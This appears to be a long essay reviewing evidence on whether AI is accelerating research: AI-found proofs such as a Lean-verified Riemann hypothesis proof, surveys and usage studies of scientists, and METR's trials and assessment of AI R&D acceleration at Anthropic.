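At most 68 of the 100 problems on djbinder's list are still open, so the pace of 64 a year can last only about 13 more months.

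### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI.

Alpöge chose the problem by picking the most famous one available. He also guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge put it at more than 250,000 pages and had not yet written a paper explaining it.

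Outsiders checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds:

1. The statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it, so Alpöge could not adjust it to suit the proof.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and got the same file.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
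4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published these criteria only nine days before they were needed, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One independent checker verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A person working full time would need about 140 years to read the proof at one line a minute. A shorter version of 76,000 lines appeared on November 25, and the same reader could finish it in about eight months. Michael Rubinstein, another mathematician, reported that computer checks confirmed that version too.

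People still had to read the statements. Alpöge also proved versions of the hypothesis for related functions, and Mathlib did not already contain those statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines each of the roughly twenty lines that state what the release proves. In two of the new statements, changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" would make the statement false, because it would then include zeros that are not on the line. Checking such details takes an expert's judgment, but the expert has to read only about twenty lines instead of 17 million.

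### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists spent decades lowering the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI's AI proved that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Doubling n multiplies the work by 8 with the school method, by about 5.2 with an exponent of 2.37, and by about 4.8 with 9/4.

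OpenAI released the proof in two parts. The October release contained the faster method, which *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the results in computer science, lists as "matrix multiplication with exponent at most 9/4." In November OpenAI added a proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

People had posed this question long before OpenAI existed. OpenAI's staff gave it to an unreleased model as part of a much larger batch. They say most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If this result did too, the model had almost no human guidance. But OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't judge how much the wording helped with most of them.

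Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that outside researchers have since proved the October result again for themselves, and that Lean has checked the exponent. Many experts had expected a different answer, so the model was not just filling in the details of a proof they had already sketched.

### More machines, the same mathematicians

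If AI is supplying research labor, the number of results should keep growing as companies add machines, even when people work no extra hours. The number of mathematicians did not grow 16-fold in 2026.

OpenAI's October release is the best evidence on this point. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9 percent. By OpenAI's account, 63 percent of these results are full solutions and another 27 percent settle special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts took just as long, each published result took about 32 hours of computing and cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000.

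The human part can be tiny. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes the method with some irony: find a problem that a respected mathematician wrote down, paste it in, add some encouragement and wait an hour or two. Agents working on separate problems don't have to wait for each other or for a person. AI therefore now looks like labor at finding proofs, in that twice as many agents should solve about twice as many problems, as long as there are enough problems of similar quality.

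This was not a controlled test, though. The machines improved while companies were using more of them, so part of the jump came from better machines. The success rate was also far below the 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Leech and colleagues note that three hours of computing is too little for the swarms of 10,000 agents OpenAI had used before. The two rates therefore don't show how quickly the returns to extra machines fall.

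Some of the work also moved to people outside the company. Only 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Checking the roughly 216 results that lack a complete Lean proof would take more than four years of full-time work if each took an expert one 40-hour week.

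AI can also do much of the translation into Lean. For ten earlier results, people wrote the papers with the model's help, and the model then produced the formal proofs, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in computing.

Work on stating problems in a form a computer can check is less advanced. The website Left to Solve offers 57,410 open problems to anyone with an AI agent and uses a proof checker, not a person, to judge the solutions. Only 1,939 of the problems, about 3 percent, are already stated in Lean.

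Mathematics could run out of worthwhile problems before it runs out of machines to work on them. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) compares such problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean. Anyone can invent an open problem, such as finding an extremely distant digit of pi, but hardly any of these would teach mathematicians anything. Tao thinks AI is using up the good problems as if they were a non-renewable resource. If so, additional AI agents will contribute less and less until people or machines find better problems.

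### Proofs and understanding

Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, object to measuring progress by the number of problems solved. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems but call problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because solving it required new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the solution until it was fit for a textbook. The medalists argue that large numbers of true-or-false answers could harm the field by cutting out this process.

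Suppose, in the task model, that finding proofs is half of mathematical research, and that choosing questions, building theories and explaining results are the other half. If people still have to do all of the other half, unlimited proofs would at most double research output when σ is 0, and at most quadruple it when σ is 0.5. A 16-fold rise in solved problems would be compatible with either limit. Nobody has measured the real share of research that goes into finding proofs, so the count of solved problems shows that AI has taken over a task, but not how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving.

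Two replies to the medalists appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects understanding to come after the proofs. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen sees a machine's checked proof as one more result to build on. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities have always rewarded producing papers. Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proofs without improving at the rest of mathematics.

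There is already some evidence that results can build on each other before people have absorbed them. One paper in the October release proves that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer quarter of the region where they might have been, and four other papers in the release cite it. Another shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions, and its proof uses two other new results from the same release. In the idea production function, the stock of ideas grows whenever a result helps produce the next one, whether or not a person understands it. A mistake would spread the same way, so Lean proofs become more valuable as these chains get longer.

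The AI proofs also draw on human ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He was stunned that OpenAI's model used it, along with two papers based on it, to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart." The model found uses that the trick's inventor had not, but it did not have to invent it. If people stopped producing ideas like this, AI would have to produce them too.

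The medalists also worry about training, since students learn by struggling with problems. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) describes trying, at about 11, to prove a case of Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences. Gowers didn't know that Euler had settled that case some 200 years earlier. The attempt failed, but it led to a general pattern, which for cubes is that the third round of differences is always 6. So a solved problem can still teach someone who doesn't look up the answer, although AI makes looking it up much more tempting.

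One way to protect understanding would be to give new and compelling explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs have received, as Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*.

### Who gets the credit

Mathematicians and AI companies also disagree about who counts as the author of an AI proof. Under the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, only people can be authors. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The same article reports that by late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI.

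The medalists' complaint is more about the people whose work the models used. They say that companies rush to announce solutions without properly citing earlier work, which raises questions of plagiarism. OpenAI consulted an outside advisory group before the October release and, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised better citations. A group named the Association for Human Mathematics still condemned the release, saying that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) compares this objection to asking the self-taught genius Ramanujan who had wanted all those strange identities.

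The dispute affects the evidence as well as people's careers. A list of authors used to show roughly whose work had produced a result. Now a paper with only human names may contain a proof that a machine found, and a paper with a company's name may depend heavily on the staff who chose the problem.

### Where a check means an experiment

Rejecting a wrong idea costs much more in most sciences than in mathematics. OpenAI's model produced something worth publishing on about one problem in eleven, which is a good rate when a computer can discard the failures for almost nothing. If each check were a $10,000 laboratory experiment, the same rate would mean spending about $108,000 on experiments for every success. Running more agents would produce more ideas to test but would not make the tests cheaper or faster.

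Experiments also take skills that people may never have written down. Antonio Auffinger, a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists and other scientists, writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that the intuition for setting up a new experiment "feels like witchcraft to me." Auffinger adds that biologists feel much the same about how mathematicians find connections.

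Faster mathematics also doesn't quickly make anyone richer. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some to follow if people come to understand the new ideas in them. The skeptics' growth figures could therefore stay flat for years even if AI had already replaced mathematicians at finding proofs.

The case carries over best to work that a program can check. Some of this is mathematics that doesn't need Lean. Epoch AI, for example, has collected open problems for which a purpose-built program can test any proposed solution. Software comes fairly close, since a company can run a program's tests in minutes, but passing them proves much less than a Lean proof does.

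## How scientists outside mathematics use AI

Outside mathematics, scientists mostly use AI for parts of their work, such as reading, writing and analyzing data. This fits the skeptics' view that AI is one more tool that helps researchers. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which can see how people use their products but want to show that the products are useful.

### What scientists ask AI to do

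Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. All three work for OpenAI at least part-time. To protect privacy, a program sorted the messages by task and nobody read them. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use.

Choosing what to study is one of the tasks that past tools left to people, so messages about research ideas matter most here. The Chinese outlet Zhidongxi gives a breakdown in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), its summary of the study:

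- In about 36 percent of these messages, scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had.
- In about 35 percent, they brought a specific problem and asked for help with it.
- In about 23 percent, they asked ChatGPT to propose research questions.

Scientists therefore supplied the question about three times as often as they asked for one. They asked especially early on, when they were still exploring possible directions. Earlier tools such as the microscope could not suggest what to study. The messages don't show how many of the AI's proposals led to a study. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (Xu, 2026) reports that Liao considers this an important open question. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, told the journal *Nature*, the source for that article, that AI could steer scientists toward the same popular topics.

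Scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request called for more expertise. This share doesn't measure how often ChatGPT was wrong, because a scientist can also reject an answer without replying, or test code by running it. In a survey of 251 participants, 45 percent named the time spent checking and correcting answers as a difficulty, making it the most common one.

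Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Hermle, Benjamin Jones, Althoff and colleagues, compares what scientists use AI for with how they spend their research time. It covers about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. A detailed Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), includes these figures for ordinary Claude and for Claude Code, the company's programming agent:

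| Type of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |

Hermle and colleagues also had a language model rate how well AI could do each research task in principle. The highest-rated fifth of tasks made up two to four times as large a share of scientists' Claude use as of their working time. Scientists hardly used Claude for the lowest-rated fifth, which includes most physical work. Hermle and colleagues surveyed 528 researchers, who said that having ideas and gathering data mattered most to their results. Scientists used Claude relatively little for those activities.

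In the task model, this pattern limits the gains because data gathering becomes the bottleneck. Hermle and colleagues estimate that current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and that automating every non-physical step could raise it 15- or 16-fold. They present these figures as scenarios rather than forecasts.

On 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers, the Anthropic classifier that sorted the sessions picked the right field 83 percent of the time and the right task 69 percent of the time. The broad categories in the table are more reliable, since many mistakes would be between similar tasks. The main results barely changed when Hermle and colleagues kept only the sessions classified with the highest confidence.

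A Stanford group also found that people usually stay in charge. It studied Claude conversations from April and May 2026 under an arrangement that let it publish results unfavorable to Anthropic. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026). But the sample covered all kinds of users, and only a small share of them are scientists.

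### What saved hours can show

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, is the largest of these studies. It combines data from 15 million interactions with Google's AI, Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

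The size of this speed-up depends on which work takes less time. If a scientist works 40 hours a week and AI saves 7 of them, work that used to take 40 hours now takes 33, which is about 1.2 times as fast. But scientists also teach, review papers and do other work that isn't research. In the dataset behind Anthropic's study, this other work takes up 63 percent of their time, which leaves 14.6 hours of research in a 40-hour week. If all 7 saved hours come from research, the same research takes 7.6 hours, which is about 1.9 times as fast.

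The scientists in OpenAI's survey also estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI. The match may be a coincidence, because the two surveys had different questions and respondents, and the 63 percent comes from a dataset built with a language model. Still, it shows that the same experience can be described as a modest number of hours or as a near doubling of research speed.

Both figures are estimates, because the scientists had to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, and many of them may not have done it that way for years. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom Xu quotes, argues that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. In OpenAI's survey, the estimates also varied by task. Respondents said programming would take 2.83 times as long without AI, but research administration only 1.35 times as long.

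Both samples probably include too many enthusiasts. Google's came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026). OpenAI's participants had applied for the plan. The company received more than 13,000 applications in the first wave and held a lottery among eligible applicants, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). The lottery doesn't make the applicants typical of scientists, but OpenAI could use it to measure what the plan achieved by comparing the later work of winners and losers, without relying on anyone's memory.

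Even an accurate count of saved hours would not show how much more science gets done, because some of that time goes into checking the AI's output. Codreanu told Hall that 89 percent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the savings on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes, so the real saving is closer to five hours if the scientists did not subtract checking time when they answered.

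Scientists may also save time on steps that were not holding them back. About 44 percent of the scientists in Google's survey said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41 percent had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25 percent had a smaller one.

The task model predicts a growing backlog when AI speeds up thinking more than testing. Suppose a laboratory had ten good ideas a year and tested them all. If AI raises that to 19 ideas and the laboratory can still test only ten, the backlog grows by nine a year. The extra ideas may still help, because the scientists can pick the best ten. But choosing well takes judgment, and Codreanu and colleagues also found a shift toward safer questions.

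If AI raised every researcher's output by 21 percent and then stopped improving, technology would end up about 6 percent higher than otherwise at the US ratio of 0.32. A speed-up of 1.9 times would raise it by about 23 percent. Both would be valuable one-time gains in the level of technology, as one would expect from a good tool.

### More projects but not more papers

The best evidence on output comes from an experiment described in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). In March 2026, economists at the company recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents. They gave 400 randomly chosen participants two months of free access to Claude Code and surveyed them and a control group over six months.

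The scientists with access started 14 percent more empirical projects than the control group, but they did not submit or post more papers. Because access was random, enthusiasm for AI can't explain the difference in projects. The finding on papers is more believable because the company had no commercial reason to want it.

Skeptics can cite this as a case where a powerful tool produced more activity and no more results. But six months is a short time in which to start, finish and write up a study, so extra papers may still follow. The free access also changed the scientists' habits less than one might expect:

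| Used AI for | Given Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

Most of the scientists with access did not use AI for these tasks, and many in the control group did. The experiment therefore measures the effect of offering an agent to people who had not sought one out. Heavy use could have a much larger effect.

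Scientists who had adopted coding agents on their own produced more research than those who had not, and an automated grader rated their work higher. But people who take up new tools early may have been more productive anyway. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20 to 40 percent between March and October 2026, so researchers running experiments on these tools will soon have trouble finding a control group that doesn't use them.

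### AlphaFold and other specialized models

AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein shapes, is the clearest example of AI as a scientific instrument. The scientists in Google's survey used specialized models like it about as much as they used coding assistants.

Codreanu and colleagues found that specialized and general-purpose models complement each other. Scientists use the general-purpose models for coding, analysis and preparing manuscripts, and the specialized ones to make predictions, classify data or generate new data in a particular field. These tasks overlap little, so each of the more than 2,600 specialized models could take over a step in some kind of research, as ENIAC took over calculating trajectories, without replacing a researcher.

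AlphaFold can save a biologist some laboratory work, but its readily available predictions also suggest new experiments, such as testing whether a molecule that seems to fit a protein really binds to it. If there are enough of these experiments, the biologist needs more laboratory time than before. In Google's survey, bottlenecks shifted toward experiments, which is some evidence that AI in general has this effect, although the survey doesn't isolate AlphaFold.

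Predictions about what a protein does are harder to use than predictions about its shape. As Hall explains, a scientist has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

### Agents that propose experiments

Unlike AlphaFold, newer agents can take on several research steps in a row. In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two of them, Google DeepMind's co-scientist and Robin, from the research organization FutureHouse. Both can propose a hypothesis, design an experiment, interpret the data and adjust their approach in response, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (2026).

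In a 2025 test, scientists at Imperial College London asked co-scientist how bacteria pass DNA between species. They had found an answer through years of experiments but had not published it, and they gave the system only public papers and data. After about two days, it proposed essentially the same explanation. One of the scientists, Tiago Costa, compared this to starting a 100-meter race at the 30-meter mark.

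Taken literally, the comparison implies a speed-up of only about 1.4 times, because the other 70 meters take as long as before. That is far less than the speed-up from several years to two days. The Imperial group knew the explanation was right because it had done the experiments. A group that started with the AI's explanation would still have had to do many of those experiments to check it.

One success also doesn't show how often such systems are wrong. The company Dewpoint Therapeutics was looking for ways to dissolve certain droplets of molecules inside cells. Co-scientist suggested the opposite, gluing the droplets together, which might stop the cell from reading a stretch of DNA called MYC. Nobody in the laboratory had thought of this, and the researchers found the idea attractive in concept, but it would take experiments to show whether it works.

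People still had to correct or steer other agents. A Stanford geneticist gave Kosmos, Edison Scientific's system, a dataset with 30 million rows. Kosmos ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. Once the geneticist pointed this out, Kosmos found a feature of cancer cells that people had not noticed before.

In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes working with Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude then found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were correct but at first of little scientific interest, so Schwartz worked with experts in each field to find questions they cared about. An agent that can work in so many fields saves a lot of labor, but in this case it also created work for the experts.

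General-purpose models are also starting to do jobs that used to require specialized ones. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. For each of five targets, some designs bound in laboratory tests, and a news report put the overall share that bound at about 11 percent. At that rate, a laboratory has to make and test about nine designs for each one that binds.

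Nine tests per success can be a very good rate if the tests are cheap and run in parallel. Binding is only an early step toward a drug, which also has to be safe and work in patients. The models also had help from specialized models, which helped supply sequences and choose which candidates to test. Their role was closer to that of a researcher using instruments than to that of an instrument, because an agent that decides when to use a specialized model does some of the work that AlphaFold leaves to the biologist.

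Hands-on work is the largest remaining gap in what AI can do. In July 2026 researchers asked Biomni, an agent from the startup Phylo, to plan the insertion of a short piece of DNA into a ring of DNA that carries genes into cells. It planned every step from assembling the pieces to checking the result, but people had to carry out the plan. Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge, likens such plans to a soufflé recipe in the hands of a cook who has never made one. He told Science and Technology Daily that they often look complete without being reliable.

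Robots could take over some of this. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automated laboratories can do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Another approach keeps the person and automates the supervision. A system called LabOS monitors the bench through a scientist's smart glasses and warns when an experiment goes off course. The AI then does the planning and the person does the manual work, which is almost the reverse of the usual roles of scientist and tool.

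### What usage records miss

Most recorded use of AI in science is assistance, as the skeptics would expect, but the records capture assistance much better than independent work. Suppose a scientist asks a chatbot to revise a paragraph 20 times, then gives Kosmos one dataset and one goal. Editing makes up 95 percent of the scientist's instructions, but the single instruction to Kosmos could account for far more of the work done, because the system may then work alone for hours.

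Anthropic's study also leaves out Claude Code runs started by another program, the ones in which people are least involved. It covers only individual subscriptions, so a company that runs thousands of agents on its own account would not appear in it. OpenAI's data include messages to Codex, its coding agent, but only from academics on one plan.

Surveys have a related limit because they measure how much time AI saves existing scientists. If AI supplied labor of its own, surveys would miss much of the gain. Three people who set 10,000 agents to work on chemistry data would count as three respondents, and each might truthfully report saving seven hours a week.

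The missing work might be large, but these studies don't show that it is. Finding it would require looking at the results of science as a whole. Papers are easiest to count, but AI makes them easier to write, so the recent surge in arXiv submissions is weak evidence of how much scientists have discovered. Citations and patents are other possible measures, but they take years to accumulate.

Biology and chemistry also lack anything like mathematicians' lists of famous open problems, where a result either settles the question or doesn't. The number of new drugs would be a more meaningful measure, but a drug an AI suggested in 2026 will probably spend years in trials. An earlier sign would be laboratories completing many more experiments without hiring more people, and the growing backlogs suggest that most have not reached that point.

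## What AI has done to research inside AI companies

If machines have begun to increase research output without more researchers, the effect should appear first inside AI companies. Their staff get the newest models before anyone else, and their experiments run on chips rather than at a laboratory bench. But the companies own nearly all the records, so outsiders have to rely on small trials, surveys and whatever the companies share.

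### Trials on programming work

In the best-known trial, AI slowed developers down. Between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent (METR 2026), yet the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster. The models they used are now far out of date, so the slowdown no longer applies, but the developers' misjudgment is still a good reason to be wary of surveys.

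METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9 percent increase in time, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

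One developer admitted to not submitting tasks to the trial that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has one task like that and eight others that take 5 hours each, with or without AI. All nine take 60 hours by hand and 42 with AI, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. If the developer submits only the other eight, the trial finds no speed-up. METR therefore thinks the true effect was probably larger than it measured, but it can't tell by how much.

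In a later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR avoided this problem by giving everyone AI and the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

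This compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so it doesn't measure how much faster people are with AI than without it. Fable 5 would make people about 3.6 times as fast as they would be by hand if Opus 4.6 had already doubled their speed, but about 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 gave them no advantage.

The pilot's figure also doesn't show how much the people contributed. METR calls these "hybrid" runs because a person and a model worked together, and it counted the person's hours. People got more done per hour with a better model. If Fable 5 could do as well alone, it would be supplying the labor for this task, and running more copies could replace adding people. Comparing these runs with runs by the model alone would test that. Even then, speeding up a script is an unusually well-defined goal, because anyone can time the result.

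### What staff report and how much code they produce

Employees' estimates are much higher than the gains measured in the trials. The median Anthropic employee reported about 4 times as much output in March 2026. By November, staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12x from the company's internal models, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

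Such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February, and objected to the size of the staff survey behind it and to how the company had framed its questions. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. For a larger survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people separately about speed and value, because finishing a task sooner doesn't make it more worth doing. Kwa notes that participants in a METR survey put their uplift at around 2.

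A company can at least count code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day into the company's programs as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa used this to estimate serial researcher uplift (faster researchers rather than more of them). The basic formula is:

uplift = M^β

- M is the increase in code, here 8.
- β is the share of their time that researchers spent on code before AI. (This is not the β in the idea production function.)

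Kwa sets β at 0.5, so the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This is much smaller than the 8-fold increase in code because the formula assumes that AI didn't help with the other half of the work, such as thinking and writing.

The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between code and other work. In most of the models in this debate, changing σ changes the answer enormously, but here it barely matters:

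| σ | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 |

The uplift is nearly the same whether code and other work are strong complements or good substitutes. If they are strong complements, researchers gain little from extra code and shift their time to other work. They would have produced 8 times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would have freed a lot of time for other work. If they are good substitutes, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough to explain the 8-fold increase. σ cannot be 0 in this model, because other work could at most double, and researchers would have no reason to more than double their code.

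The answer depends much more on β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend on code. Kwa chose 50 percent because it was about the median of what people said was reasonable. The same 8-fold increase gives an uplift of only 1.9 if the share was 30 percent, and 4.3 if it was 70 percent.

The formula also treats a new line of code as equal to an old one, which probably overstates the uplift. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa also considers a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

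Kwa doubts that wordy code explains most of the increase in code per person. In the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, the amount per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level in the next two quarters, even though the newer models did not seem much wordier than earlier ones.

Some of the new code may also have little value. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that people can now easily generate so much low-value code that the share of code written by AI rises much faster than their real output. A reader of Kwa's estimate similarly said that people can test more product ideas than before but find good ones about as often.

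These objections would have to be very strong to bring the uplift far below 2. With β at 0.5, it falls below 2 only if useful code has grown less than 4-fold, which would mean that at least half of the code people now merge is padding or nearly worthless. But if AI made the rest of the work just 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise to about 3.2. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree.

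Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.8 would make research about 1.8 times as fast, because faster staff still have to share the same compute. Anthropic itself gave a lower estimate in April 2026, saying AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace and was helping mainly with engineering rather than research judgment.

Counting code per person can't show whether AI is a tool or a worker. Code from an agent that ran alone all weekend would raise Anthropic's figure just as much as code an employee wrote quickly with an agent's help.

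### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In August 2026 METR got a much closer look at Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for more than 11 weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the work.

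The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on which models METR includes and how it analyzes them, and other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers, the figure is only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that without the unreleased models, someone could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its old pace.

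Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. These figures apply to well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on more and more of the company's benchmarks, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this.

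Outsiders can't check the 80 percent. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The cuts include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which readers would most need to judge the cause. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question.

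There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgment. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

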